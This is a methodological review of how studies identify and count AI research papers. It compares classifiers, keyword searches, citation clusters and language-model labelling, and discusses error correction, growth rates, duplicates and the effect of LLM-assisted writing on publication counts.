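The team then averaged the two models' outputs. If a paper's title scores 0.88 and its abstract 0.40, the average is 0.64, so the paper counts as AI with a cut-off of 0.5. A high-scoring title can therefore make up for an abstract that is mostly about patients or proteins.

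To check the results, twelve experts labelled 1,320 papers, 220 from each science, without seeing the model's answers. Three experts labelled each paper, and the majority label was used. The experts agreed almost completely, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.964 out of a maximum of 1. The model's F1 score against the majority labels was 0.875.

That score is good but hard to apply to the whole collection, because AI papers are so rare in these sciences. If the sample was random, only about ten of its 1,320 papers should have been AI papers, and the F1 would depend on a handful of cases. If the team deliberately included more AI papers, precision would be lower in the full collection than in the sample, for the same reason as with CSET's classifier. The team acknowledges that the model also misses papers that use AI without mentioning it in the title or abstract. The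 model found 310,957 AI papers, which the team used to study the citations and topical breadth of research that uses AI.

### Searching widely, then filtering

Running a large model on hundreds of millions of papers takes a lot of compute, and most of those papers have nothing to do with AI. Several teams therefore start with a high-recall search that takes little compute, then use a better model to remove the false matches.

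In *An ensemble approach for research article classification* (2024), Lu et al. searched Web of Science for "artificial intelligence", ranked the keywords of the 95,835 results by frequency, and reviewed those that appeared at least 200 times. They kept any they were unsure about, because a filter could remove bad matches later. They combined the resulting 196 keywords with search terms from an earlier study and Web of Science's own AI categories.

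The filter used SciBERT, a decision tree and a search for particular text patterns, and another model combined their outputs into one classification. Lu et al. trained it on 4,000 hand-labelled papers, and in cross-validation it had a precision of 92% and a recall of 97%.

A filter can't recover papers that the search missed. If a search finds 90% of AI papers and the filter keeps 97% of those, overall recall is 0.90 × 0.97, or 87%. Recall measured only on the search results would be 97%, because it leaves out the papers the search missed.

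Ding and colleagues also began by searching for keywords in the titles and abstracts of OpenAlex papers. They then used embeddings from a pipeline called GPT-SciBERT to remove papers that contained a keyword but weren't about AI, and sorted the rest into foundational, adaptation, tool and discussion papers. The method may undercount tool papers in particular, because a chemistry paper that applies an existing model and names only the software might be excluded before the sorting step.

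*DeepDiveAI* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the keyword search with an LSTM, an older and faster kind of neural network. The training data included 22,000 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML as positive examples and 22,000 from distant subjects such as agriculture, nursing and dentistry as negative examples. The LSTM then selected 9.48 million candidates from a database of 92 million records.

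Next, the team had Qwen2.5-Plus, a language model from Alibaba, label a random tenth of the candidates as AI, not AI or ambiguous. They counted the ambiguous papers as not AI, trained BERT on the labels and ran it on all the candidates. This left 4.43 million AI papers from 1956 to 2023.

The LSTM classified 98.6% of its test papers correctly, but those papers came from the same easy mixture of machine learning and distant subjects. For a harder test, experts labelled 1,963 papers from computer science journals and conferences, and the LSTM's accuracy fell to 70%. BERT found 99% of the AI papers in this set but correctly rejected only 37% of the others. The published scores imply that about two-thirds of the papers in the set were AI papers, so labelling every paper as AI would have given an F1 of about 0.81, not far below BERT's 0.87.

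These results show many false positives in computer science, although Zhou and colleagues describe their final model as having few. The dataset is useful for finding AI papers that other methods miss, but its count of 4.43 million is probably too high.

### Labels written by a language model

Qwen2.5 scored an F1 of 0.92 on the experts' test, higher than the BERT model trained on its labels. Labeling all 9.48 million candidates with Qwen2.5 would have been slow and costly, so Zhou and colleagues used it only to produce training data.

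Toney-Wails and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now long out of date, could identify AI papers from arXiv titles and abstracts. They tried nine prompts. Which role they gave the model (reader, researcher or expert) made almost no difference. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from below 80% to above 90% when they told it to choose "AI" only if it was confident and added that some science papers would fall outside the field. GPT-4 reached 94% with the best prompts.

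Accuracy is a lenient measure here, since a method that labelled no papers as AI would still classify 84% of CSET's arXiv test papers correctly. The models may also have seen arXiv papers with their categories during training. GPT-4 classified 98% of the cs.AI papers correctly, and the team suspected that it had memorised some of them. Its probabilities were also unreliable. The team asked for the probability that a paper was relevant to AI, but the median answer for papers that GPT-4 correctly rejected was 0.95, apparently because it gave its confidence in the label instead.

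The team then had GPT label about 76,000 OpenAlex papers from all fields and trained SPECTER on those labels. GPT labelled only 1,840 of the papers as AI, but the new classifier recognised more papers from AI conferences than the one trained on over a million arXiv papers. One likely reason is that the new negative examples came from all of science, not just the subjects on arXiv. But the test contained only AI conference papers, so it measured only recall and favoured a classifier that labels more papers as AI.

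Later work applied language models to narrower topics. In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) looked for papers on developing large language models. They prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to summarise each paper's problem and methods in a sentence, then prompted it again to classify the paper from that summary. On a labelled sample, precision was 88% and recall was 100%. For chip design and manufacturing, recall was only 73%. For large language models, ETO runs the prompts only on papers that its SPECTER models have already labelled AI. For chips, it runs them only on papers with chemistry, engineering, physics or materials science among their three highest-scoring subjects. Any relevant papers that these filters exclude are therefore missed.

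Newer projects use language models for testing as well as training, as OpenAlex did with its October 2026 topic classifier. *bitnet classifier explorer* presents a classifier for 304 subfields, including AI and machine learning. Its developers ran it on 14.6 million papers because OpenAlex's labels are less reliable for research from before 2000. They tested it on labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used Claude Opus 4.7 for the hardest tenth. Scores like these measure agreement with a language model, so a classifier will score well even if it and the model both draw the boundary of AI in the same unusual place.

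### Labels from research clusters

The classifiers described so far rely on each paper's own text, and most need that text to be in English. Citations can help identify AI papers without using their text. CSET groups papers into research clusters, whose members cite one another more than they cite papers in other clusters. If most papers in a cluster are about AI, the rest may be too, whatever language they are in.

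In 2021 CSET calculated the share of AI papers in each cluster and highlighted clusters where it was at least 10%. Schoeberl and colleagues used a stricter rule, counting every paper in a cluster as AI if a majority of its English and Chinese papers were AI papers. They identified AI papers by the arXiv classifier's labels for English papers and by keyword matches for Chinese ones.

Suppose a cluster has 200 papers, of which 150 are in English or Chinese, and 80 of those 150 are AI papers. That is a majority, so all 200 papers get the AI label. These include the 50 papers in other languages, which no text classifier could label, but also the 70 that the classifier or keywords had rejected. If only 74 of the 150 had been AI papers, the rule would have excluded the whole cluster, including those 74. The rule works well for a cluster about image recognition but badly for one about a disease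 that half of the researchers study with neural networks.

According to ETO's *Documentation* of the dataset, CSET has built the clusters from the similarity of papers' titles and abstracts, as well as from citations, since December 2025, and there are now about 91,000 clusters. A multilingual embedding model measures the similarity, which makes it easier to group papers written in different languages. An algorithm then searches for a grouping with many links inside clusters and few between them.

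The algorithm has a random element, so repeated runs can put the same paper in different clusters. To make the results more stable, ETO first clusters only papers with enough citation links, ignoring links that make the grouping change from run to run. It then adds the remaining papers to the clusters they are most closely connected to. New papers join existing clusters until the next full update, when the whole grouping changes, so ETO warns that the clusters can't be tracked through time. Anyone using them to measure the growth of AI research would have to apply one grouping to all years.

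### Whose definition of AI?

Every classifier reproduces the definition of AI in its training labels, so a high score shows only that it has learned that definition. The definitions differ a good deal:

| Classifier | Papers it learned to call AI | Papers it learned to reject |
|---|---|---|
| CSET's arXiv classifier | arXiv papers in the AI categories | All other arXiv papers |
| Hao and colleagues | Natural science papers in AI venues | A random 1% of other natural science papers |
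| Lu et al. | Papers that the team judged to be AI | Papers that the team judged not to be AI |
| Toney-Wails and colleagues | OpenAlex papers that GPT labelled AI | OpenAlex papers that GPT labelled non-AI |
| DeepDiveAI's LSTM | NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML papers | Papers from distant subjects |
| DeepDiveAI's BERT | Candidates that Qwen2.5 labelled AI | Candidates that Qwen2.5 rejected or found ambiguous |

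Schoeberl and colleagues list a NeurIPS 2018 paper among the conference papers that CSET's arXiv classifier rejected. The paper is on algorithms for distributed optimisation, a branch of mathematics that machine learning relies on. DeepDiveAI's rule, by contrast, treats any NeurIPS paper as an example of AI.

Some choices in defining AI research matter little. Dunham and colleagues left out information retrieval and neural and evolutionary computing, but about 40% of the papers in each were already counted because they were also in one of the AI categories. Adding the rest would have increased their 107,380 AI papers by about 3,800, or 3.5%. Whether to include papers that use AI as well as those that develop it matters much more. arXiv's guidelines allow authors to file applications of machine learning under cs.LG, so a classifier trained on arXiv labels can't separate papers that develop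 AI from papers that use it.

The training labels are also mostly recent, with about 80% of the AI papers in CSET's newer arXiv data dating from 2018 or later. Dunham and colleagues had already found that their classifier did worse on papers from earlier years, largely because it had fewer examples of them. If recall is lower for 2010 than for 2019, the field will appear to grow faster than it did. For studies of trends, Dunham and colleagues suggest comparing the results with those of separate models trained on each period.

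## How far the identification methods agree

In 2023, Schoeberl and colleagues applied four of CSET's methods to the same papers: the keyword list, fields of study, research clusters and the arXiv-trained classifier. They compared the results for arXiv papers with the categories that authors had chosen, and counted how many papers from the 13 AI conferences each method labelled as AI. The merged corpus of 72.6 million papers has no expert labels, so they could only compare the methods with each other on that corpus.

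| | Keywords | Fields of study | Research clusters | arXiv classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision on arXiv | 79% | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| Recall on arXiv | 62% | 64% | 72% | 87% |
| F1 on arXiv | 69% | 71% | 80% | 88% |
| Recall on AI conference papers | 50% | 44% | 76% | 81% |
| AI papers in the merged corpus | 2.49 million | 2.72 million | 1.73 million | 2.71 million |
| Share that no other method found | 28% | 22% | 10% | 23% |
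| Author in China | 44% | 41% | 35% | 38% |
| Author in the United States | 13% | 13% | 13% | 14% |

The classifier did best on both tests, while keywords and fields of study missed at least half of the conference papers. The clusters gave the lowest count in the merged corpus, partly because CSET considered only clusters with at least 50 papers, five of them recent.

The other three methods gave similar totals but chose different papers. The keyword search and the classifier shared only about 1.36 million papers, roughly half of each list. About five million papers appeared on at least one of the four methods' lists, 2.6 million on two or more, and about 595,000 (about one in eight) on all four.

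China leads the United States under all four methods, but by different margins. Papers with a Chinese author outnumber those with an American author by 3.4 to 1 in the keyword results and by 2.7 to 1 in the classifier's. Language probably explains part of the difference between these ratios, because the classifier processes only English text. Of the keyword results, 26% have Chinese text, compared with 19% of the classifier's. CSET recommends using the classifier for English text and keywords for Chinese text, although it hasn't measured how accurate the Chinese keywords are.

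These counts describe the corpus in 2023. According to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, CSET has since removed the Web of Science data, and the corpus lost about 7% of its publications, fairly evenly across regions and fields.

For a narrow topic, different searches can find almost none of the same papers. In *When AI Classifies*, Cheng and Schintler (2026) used the same AI terms in five searches for AI papers within public administration, the study of how governments are organised and run. In Web of Science, searching titles, abstracts and author keywords found 959 papers, and searching the terms that Web of Science derives from a paper's references found 133. In OpenAlex, searching titles and abstracts found 204 papers, keywords 387 and concepts 494. Only two papers with a DOI were in both the larger Web of Science list and the OpenAlex concept list.

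The true overlap may be larger, since about 40% of the papers found through OpenAlex's labels had no DOI to match. The two databases also define public administration differently, so the searches started from different papers. Even so, the choice of list would affect how the subject appears to have grown. The median paper in the largest Web of Science list dates from 2024, which suggests a sudden boom in research, but the OpenAlex labels show fairly steady growth since 1980. Cheng and Schintler ran their searches in April 2026, before OpenAlex replaced its keywords, so the results might be different now.

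### Testing a classifier on its own definition

The arXiv test favours CSET's classifier because the test labels follow the same definition of AI as the training labels. Suppose a paper on search engines uses machine learning, but its authors file it only under information retrieval, which CSET doesn't count as AI. A keyword search that finds the paper is marked wrong, and a classifier that has learned to reject such papers is marked right.

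The clusters share some of this advantage because CSET labelled their English papers with its 2019 classifier, which was also trained on arXiv data. The newer classifier classifies 70% of the papers in the cluster results as AI research, but this agreement is weak evidence that either method is right.

The conference test is more independent, since reviewers decide which papers a conference accepts. The classifier's recall of 81% suggests it has learned something broader than how authors use arXiv. But many conference papers are also on arXiv, and Schoeberl and colleagues say the training data include many of them. The test also can't detect false positives.

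Toney-Wails and colleagues tested an arXiv-trained classifier on about 50,800 papers from the same 13 conferences. Its recall was 73%, compared with 82% for a classifier trained on GPT's labels and 48% for one trained on OpenAlex's concepts. It found 93% of the papers from EMNLP, a language conference, but only 21% of those from SIGIR and the World Wide Web conference. SIGIR specialises in information retrieval, so CSET's definition of AI probably explains most of the SIGIR papers it missed. The definition can't explain why the classifier missed more than a quarter of the papers from NeurIPS and ICML, the leading machine learning conferences. Some of those may be about optimisation or statistics.

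### Comparisons with other labels

Two later studies tested keyword searches without using arXiv's categories. Lu et al. used their 4,000 hand-labelled papers to test Web of Science's AI category and a keyword search from Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021), *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, searched titles, abstracts and author keywords for 203 terms. For 121,533 papers whose authors acknowledged using a supercomputer, they compared the results with labels that Gemma 2, a Google language model, assigned from the full text. They checked 200 of the papers that Gemma 2 had labelled AI and found that 195 used AI.

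| Method | Compared with | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's keywords | arXiv categories | 79% | 62% |
| 203 keywords in Scopus | Gemma 2, reading full text | 79% | 62% |
| Liu, Shapira and Yue's search | Hand labels | 98% | 67% |
| Web of Science's AI category | Hand labels | 93% | 33% |

The three keyword searches used different terms, databases and reference labels, yet each missed between 33% and 38% of the AI papers. Precision depends more on the choice of terms. The Scopus list includes "virtual reality" and "objective function", which often appear in papers unrelated to AI. Liu and colleagues used a stricter rule, accepting a new term automatically only if at least 70% of the papers containing it also matched one of their core AI terms. They checked borderline terms by hand.

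Lu et al. drew their 4,000 papers from a collection they had built partly with Liu's search terms, so all the recall figures from that test are somewhat too high. The effect is probably small, because when they ran their model on 2,500 random Web of Science papers, 105 of the 110 it labelled as AI were already in the collection. Liu's search finds about 660,000 AI papers from 2013 to 2022, while this model finds just over a million.

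Field labels and keywords also differ in the kind of AI paper they find. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) reports a hand check of 100 papers that contained AI terms, of which 17 were false positives. Of the other 83, only 14 had one of Microsoft's AI field labels. The remaining 69 applied AI to something else, and an analyst who relied on the labels would have missed them.

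People don't always agree on what counts as AI either. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) asked four colleagues from different disciplines to classify a list of technical terms. All four classified 60 of the final 115 terms as AI-related. People who later read abstracts and classified the methods as AI or not agreed 75% of the time. One difficult case was elastic net regularisation, which belongs to both statistics and machine learning.

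### When AI papers are rare

In the arXiv test, CSET's classifier wrongly labelled about 4,000 of the 197,217 non-AI papers as AI, a false-positive rate of 2.0%. Such errors lower precision more in collections where AI papers are rarer. If the classifier had the same error rates on a million papers, of which 1% were about AI, it would find 8,700 of the 10,000 AI papers but also wrongly label about 20,000 of the other 990,000. Its precision would then be 8,700 / 28,700, or 30%.

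The real false-positive rate may be lower outside arXiv, where fewer papers resemble AI research. Toney-Wails and colleagues provide a rough check. They tested their GPT-trained classifier on 11,456 papers from all fields, of which GPT had labelled 276 as AI. Precision was 70% and recall 92%, which implies about 109 false positives among the other 11,180 papers, or 1%. This rate may not apply to CSET's classifier, because theirs is a different one and was scored against GPT's labels. But even a 1% false-positive rate would reduce precision to about 50% in a collection where 1% of papers are about AI.

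When AI papers are rare, two methods can also seem to agree more than they do. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares a language model's labels with those of Hao and colleagues' classifier for the natural sciences. Precision, recall and F1 were all above 0.99 for non-AI papers, but agreement was lower for AI papers. The high scores for non-AI papers are weak evidence of agreement. If two methods each label 10 papers out of 1,000 as AI and have only five in common, they agree on 985 of the 990 papers that each labels non-AI (99.5%), but on only five of the 10 that each labels AI (50%).

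### Correcting a count for errors

If precision and recall are known for a collection, the correction is simple:

true count = labelled papers × precision / recall

In Bianchini's comparison, keywords labelled 10,946 papers as AI. Multiplying by the precision (0.794) and dividing by the recall (0.621) gives about 14,000, which matches Gemma's count. The match is guaranteed because the precision and recall come from the same papers.

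For a new collection, precision will change with the share of AI papers, so the false-positive rate is a better starting point. The labelled papers consist of the AI papers that the classifier found and the other papers that it labelled by mistake:

labelled share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (labelled share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

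About 85% of CSET's merged corpus has English text, or 61.7 million papers. The classifier labelled 2.71 million of these as AI, a share of 4.4%. With a recall of 87%, the corrected count depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Corrected number of AI papers | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% (as on arXiv) | 1.7 million | 55% |
| 1.0% | 2.4 million | 78% |
| 0.5% | 2.8 million | 89% |
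| 0% | 3.1 million | 100% |

If the false-positive rate is about 0.6%, the false positives and missed papers cancel out, and the original count is right. Nobody knows the real rate for this corpus, so the correction mainly shows how uncertain the count is. Recall is also uncertain. If it were 75% and the false-positive rate were 1%, there would be 2.8 million AI papers instead of 2.4 million.

The best remedy is to label a random sample from the corpus itself. Labeling a few hundred of the papers that the classifier accepted would give a good estimate of precision. Recall is harder to measure, because the missed papers are scattered among tens of millions of others. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 87%, a sample of 1,000 rejected papers would contain only about five AI papers.

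False positives can also make growth look smaller than it is. Suppose the true share of AI papers rises from 1% to 4%, while recall stays at 87% and the false-positive rate at 2%. The labelled share rises from 2.9% to 5.4%, so a fourfold increase looks like less than a doubling.

### What abstracts leave out

A paper can use AI without mentioning it in the abstract. A biologist might report a finding about cells in the abstract and name the neural network that counted them only in the methods section. A method that reads only titles and abstracts will miss this paper. A test whose labels come from the same text won't detect the error, because the people who write the labels see no mention of AI either.

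Castro-Torres and colleagues compared identifying AI papers from their abstracts with identifying them from the methods sections of their full text, using 347,522 papers published in *PLOS ONE* between 2003 and 2024. For both sources, they prompted a language model to extract the research methods and classify them as AI or not.

| Papers reporting AI methods | In the abstract | In the full text |
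|---|---|---|
| All papers | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Up to 2019 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| 2020 to 2024 | 4.6% | 12.4% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 5.0% | 17.0% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.4% | 11.2% |
| Life sciences | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| Medical sciences | 1.5% | 4.5% |

Identifying AI papers by full text gave more than three times as many overall as identifying them by abstract. The gap also varies by field. The AI share of social science papers is about 1.6 times the share of medical papers when measured by abstract, but 2.5 times when measured by full text.

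Castro-Torres and colleagues conclude that the trends are consistent, since AI use rises whether it is identified from abstracts or from full texts. But between the two periods, the share grew about 4.2-fold by abstract and only 2.2-fold by full text. They suggest that authors now describe AI methods in more standard terms, which makes the methods easier to spot in abstracts. If so, some of the growth measured from abstracts reflects a change in wording.

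The full-text figures come from *PLOS ONE*, which publishes mostly quantitative research, so AI is probably more common there than in the literature as a whole. The team also didn't measure false positives in the full texts. If false positives accounted for two percentage points in each period, the real shares would be 3.6% and 10.4%, and growth would be 2.9-fold, still well below the estimate from abstracts.

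Databases sometimes list other text as a paper's abstract. Kim, Holst and Ginis (2026), in *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*, examined 10,000 English-language journal articles that OpenAlex listed as having an abstract and found that the text was unusable or incomplete in 12% of them. Some records contained a cookie notice or a file name, and others stopped after 200 characters. Kim and colleagues expect more errors in uncited papers and papers in other languages, which the sample excluded.

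The problem affects 20.5% of records from before 2000 but only 6.5% of those from 2020 onwards. Classifiers will therefore tend to miss a larger share of older AI papers, which exaggerates the field's growth. A constant false-positive rate understates it, and nobody has measured both effects for the same collection.

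## Publication counts and the growth of the field

In the latest AI Index, Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 AI papers for 2013 and 258,000 for 2024. The count covers only English-language papers in computer science. The 2024 total was 6.3% higher than the 2023 total, and AI papers made up 40.9% of all computer science publications in OpenAlex that year.

A growth rate makes it easier to compare this series with others. The count grew by a factor of 258/102, or 2.53, in 11 years, so

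annual growth = 2.53^(1/11) − 1 = 8.8%

doubling time = ln 2 / ln 1.088 = 8.2 years

At the 2024 rate of 6.3%, doubling would take more than 11 years. But a rate from a single year is sensitive to small gaps in the data. If OpenAlex had not yet indexed 3% of the papers from 2024, the real growth that year would be 9.6%, and the apparent slowdown would disappear.

The AI Index gives two different figures for the share of these papers published in journals. The share is 62.8% in the text, but the chart shows 124,000 journal papers, about 48% of the total. The chart is probably right, because it also shows 62,500 papers in repositories such as arXiv. If journals had 62.8% of the papers and conferences had 23.8%, as the text states, fewer than 35,000 would be left for everything else, including repositories.

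The topic figures are also easy to misread. The 37% in the text for machine learning is its share of all the topic labels in the chart, and a paper can have several labels. About 196,000 papers, roughly three-quarters of the total, have the machine learning label.

### Countries and sectors

China had the largest share of any country in 2024, but OpenAlex had no country for nearly two-fifths of the papers:

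| | Share of all AI papers | Share of those with a known country |
|---|---|---|
| China | 17.8% | 29% |
| Europe | 11.1% | 18% |
| India | 7.6% | 12% |
| United States | 7.3% | 12% |
| Rest of the world | 17.1% | 28% |
| Unknown | 39.3% | |

The share of papers with no known country jumped in 2024, probably because of changes in OpenAlex's metadata, according to Stanford HAI. This lowers the other shares even if nothing else changes. For example, if a country always has 12% of the papers whose country is known, and the unknown share rises from 20% to 39%, the country's share of all papers falls from 9.6% to 7.3%. The American share fell by three percentage points in 2024, and the jump may explain some of that fall.

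India's narrow lead over the United States therefore means little. China's lead is more reliable. The AI Index has 2.4 Chinese papers for every American one, close to the ratio of 2.7 from CSET's classifier.

A count of papers mainly measures academic research. Among papers whose authors have a known affiliation, academic institutions produced 68.1%, government institutions 12.4%, companies 11.5% and non-profits 4.6%. Companies had a larger share in the United States (about a quarter) and in China (18%), where government institutions produced another 25%. By contrast, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI.

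### Why the totals differ

Other counts of AI papers range from about 100,000 to more than four million. The lowest is from *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which used only papers from 13 leading conferences.

| Source | Papers searched | Years | What counts as AI | AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 13 leading AI conferences | 2000–2024 | Every paper | 106,622 |
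| Stanford HAI | English-language computer science papers in OpenAlex | 2024 only | Papers with AI topics from the CSO Classifier | 258,000 |
| Hao and colleagues | 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences | 1980–2025 | Papers that use AI | 310,957 (0.75%) |
| Schoeberl and colleagues | 72.6 million papers from all fields | 2010 onwards | Depends on which of four methods | 1.7 to 2.7 million |
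| Zhou and colleagues | 92.3 million records from all fields | 1956–2023 | Papers that a BERT model labels as AI | 4.43 million |
| Duede and colleagues | Papers with English abstracts in 20 fields | 2022 only | Any engagement with AI | Nearly 9% of papers |

The AI Index figure is much smaller than CSET's mainly because it covers a single year. If the AI Index series grew smoothly from 2013 to 2024, the total for those twelve years is about 2.0 million papers. CSET's count starts three years earlier and includes AI papers from every field, which probably accounts for most of the remaining difference.

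Zhou and colleagues searched a larger database over a longer period, so shares are more comparable than totals. They identified 4.8% of the database as AI papers, compared with 3.7% for CSET's classifier. False positives in computer science were common in their tests and could explain the gap.

Hao and colleagues counted 310,957 papers spanning 45 years. Their total is low because they excluded computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop most AI methods. The AI Index counted more than four-fifths as many papers for 2024 alone. The two sets should hardly overlap, so neither total can replace the other.

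The largest gap is between their 0.75% and the nearly 9% that Duede and colleagues found. The figures differ partly because the 0.75% is an average since 1980, including decades when few scientists used AI, while the 9% is for 2022, after years of rapid growth. Duede and colleagues also included computer science and counted papers that discuss AI without using it. The 9% is therefore a badly misleading estimate of how many natural scientists use AI, though the 0.75% is too low for today.

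At the other extreme, the top conferences accepted fewer than half as many papers in 25 years as the AI Index counts for 2024 alone. This smaller set is better for tracking the research that leading reviewers consider important, but it leaves out nearly all applications of AI in other fields.

Some of these studies report growth in AI's share of papers rather than in the number of AI papers. Duede and colleagues found that the share rose by 1,293% between 1985 and 2022, which is about 14-fold, or 7.4% a year. In Hao and colleagues' data, the share rose about 52-fold in biology (9.2% a year) and 11-fold in geology (5.4% a year) from 1980 to 2025.

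These rates aren't directly comparable with the 8.8% from the AI Index, because the total number of papers was growing too. If the whole literature grew by 4% a year and AI's share of it by 7.4%, the number of AI papers would grow by 1.04 × 1.074 − 1, or 11.7% a year. The number would double in just over six years, while the share would take almost ten.

### Why preprint counts grow faster

The number of AI preprints has grown much faster than the AI Index series. In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, Contaldi (2026) fitted a growth trend to arXiv's monthly counts from January 2022 to November 2025, allowing for seasonal patterns, and compared later months with that trend. The doubling times here are calculated from the growth rates.

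| arXiv category | Papers, September 2026 | Annual growth, 2022–2025 | Doubling time | December 2025 to September 2026, compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cs.AI (artificial intelligence) | 6,008 | 46.6% | 1.8 years | −4.9% |
| cs.CL (language) | 2,880 | 44.1% | 1.9 years | −21.0% |
| cs.LG (machine learning) | 5,730 | 17.7% | 4.3 years | +5.5% |
| All computer science | 19,618 | 24.2% | 3.2 years | +5.5% |
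| No computer science category | 19,649 | 8.1% | 8.9 years | +17.1% |

A paper counts in every category its authors list, so the first three rows overlap. Even with this double counting, they add up to 14,618 papers a month, or about 175,000 a year, which is well below the AI Index total for 2024. However, the three categories leave out computer vision and robotics.

The number of AI preprints has grown faster than the number of AI papers partly because posting preprints has become a norm among AI researchers. Suppose the number of AI papers grows by 9% a year, and the share that authors also post to arXiv doubles from 20% to 40% in four years. The number of AI preprints would then grow by about 30% a year. Preprints can't keep growing faster than papers indefinitely, because the share can't exceed 100%.

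Another reason may be that authors now add cs.AI to papers they would once have filed only under a narrower category. This would raise the cs.AI count even if the research stayed the same. Most current AI is machine learning, so it seems unlikely that research on AI would grow by 47% a year and research on machine learning by only 18%.

Preprints also appear sooner than journal articles, and they include papers that reviewers later reject. This makes arXiv better for spotting recent changes but worse for measuring how much AI research there is.

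arXiv's own figures for cs.AI seem to conflict with Contaldi's. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes an arXiv chart in which cs.AI submissions grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled. In Contaldi's data, cs.AI grew by 40.5% in the first nine months of 2025 and 42.7% in the same months of 2026, which makes it only about twice as large as in 2024. Contaldi includes papers whose main category is something else. If arXiv's chart leaves those out, and more authors now choose cs.AI as their main category, both figures could be right. Until someone settles this, the sixfold figure is a poor basis for a growth estimate.

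arXiv as a whole has also sped up. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. The first doubling took almost eight years and the second took two.

### Duplicates, delays and missing languages

Counting each copy of a paper as a separate work inflates publication counts. OpenAlex can receive copies of the same paper from the publisher, arXiv and every university repository that holds one. In November 2026, it merged 17,315,197 duplicate works, about 3.5% of its roughly half a billion works.

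According to *17 million duplicate works merged* (Casey M, 2026), records that shared a DOI were always easy to merge. The old software merged other records only if they had the same title and the same first-author surname. It found 70.7% of the duplicates, and 76.9% of its matches were correct. Some of the wrong matches merged different papers with the same generic title, which made counts too low.

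The new software picks the ten works most similar to a record. A small language model then compares the record with each of them, and OpenAlex merges two records only if the model's confidence is at least 99%. The software finds 92.2% of duplicates, and 99.1% of its matches are correct. OpenAlex still keeps a conference paper separate from the journal article it became, so a study published in both forms counts twice.

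The 2026 AI Index came out before this merge, so repeating the count today would probably give lower figures. Nobody has published how many of the duplicates are AI papers. The number may be high, because AI researchers often post a preprint and then publish the same work at a conference, sometimes under a new title.

Duplicates inflate the totals, but they affect the growth rate only if their share changes over time. Suppose they made up 5% of the AI Index count in 2013 and 15% in 2024. Without them, the counts would be about 97,000 and 219,000, and growth would be 7.7% a year instead of 8.8%.

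Late indexing has the opposite effect, making counts for recent years too low. The number of AI papers in the dataset from Zhou and colleagues peaks around 2020, although the AI Index series was still rising in 2024. They ended their data at 2023 because the 2024 records were incomplete, but records for the years just before 2024 may also have been missing. The same delay distorts the split between venues, because a paper that will eventually appear in a journal counts as a repository paper until the database adds the journal version.

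Restricting CSET's keyword results to papers with English text would remove only 4% of them. Chinese text appears in 26% of the results, so most of those papers must also have a title or abstract in English. The true share of AI papers lost is larger than 4%, since CSET had no keywords in languages other than English and Chinese and would have missed a paper written only in Russian or Japanese.

A bigger problem is that a database may omit a country's journals entirely. CSET's corpus includes a large Chinese database, and about 46% of the classifier's AI papers with a known country have a Chinese author, compared with 29% in the AI Index. The AI Index covers only computer science, so missing journals may not explain the whole difference, but China's share of AI research is probably higher than the AI Index suggests.

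### Papers written with language models

Language models have made papers quicker to write, so the number of papers is now a less reliable measure of the amount of research. Researchers could publish 20% more papers without doing any more research.

The change is likely to matter in AI, because computer scientists took up these tools early. *Quantifying LLM Usage in Scientific Papers*, a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), uses changes in word frequency to estimate how much of the text in 1.12 million papers came from language models. Between January 2020 and September 2024, the estimated share grew most and fastest in computer science. It was also higher in shorter papers and among authors who often post preprints.

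Such estimates describe how papers are written and can't show whether more are being written. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the effect on output using 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They treated an author as having adopted a language model from the first month in which software detected its use in one of the author's abstracts. They then compared the author's output before and after adoption with that of similar authors who hadn't adopted one. Output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, a repository for social science and law.

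*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) shows that the method can produce such an increase even if language models have no effect. Suppose an author posts one paper a month on average, with random variation, and the software flags a fifth of all papers at random. The month before the first flagged paper can't contain a flagged paper, and months without one tend to have fewer papers, so that month averages only 0.8 papers. After the first flag, the average returns to 1, and the author appears 25% more productive even though their underlying rate hasn't changed.

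They then repeated the analysis on real arXiv data. Output rose by about 43% with a detector similar to the original, about 45% when they instead flagged abstracts that contained ordinary words ("data", "paper" or "find"), and about 35% when they flagged abstracts at random. They also ran the detector on papers from before ChatGPT existed and still found an increase of about 12%.

Language models may still raise output, but the 36% figure is not good evidence of how much. It also wouldn't apply directly to AI research, because Kusumegi and colleagues excluded the core AI categories to avoid confusing the effect of language models with the growth of the field. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this evidence, concludes only that use of these tools is associated with higher output or faster production.

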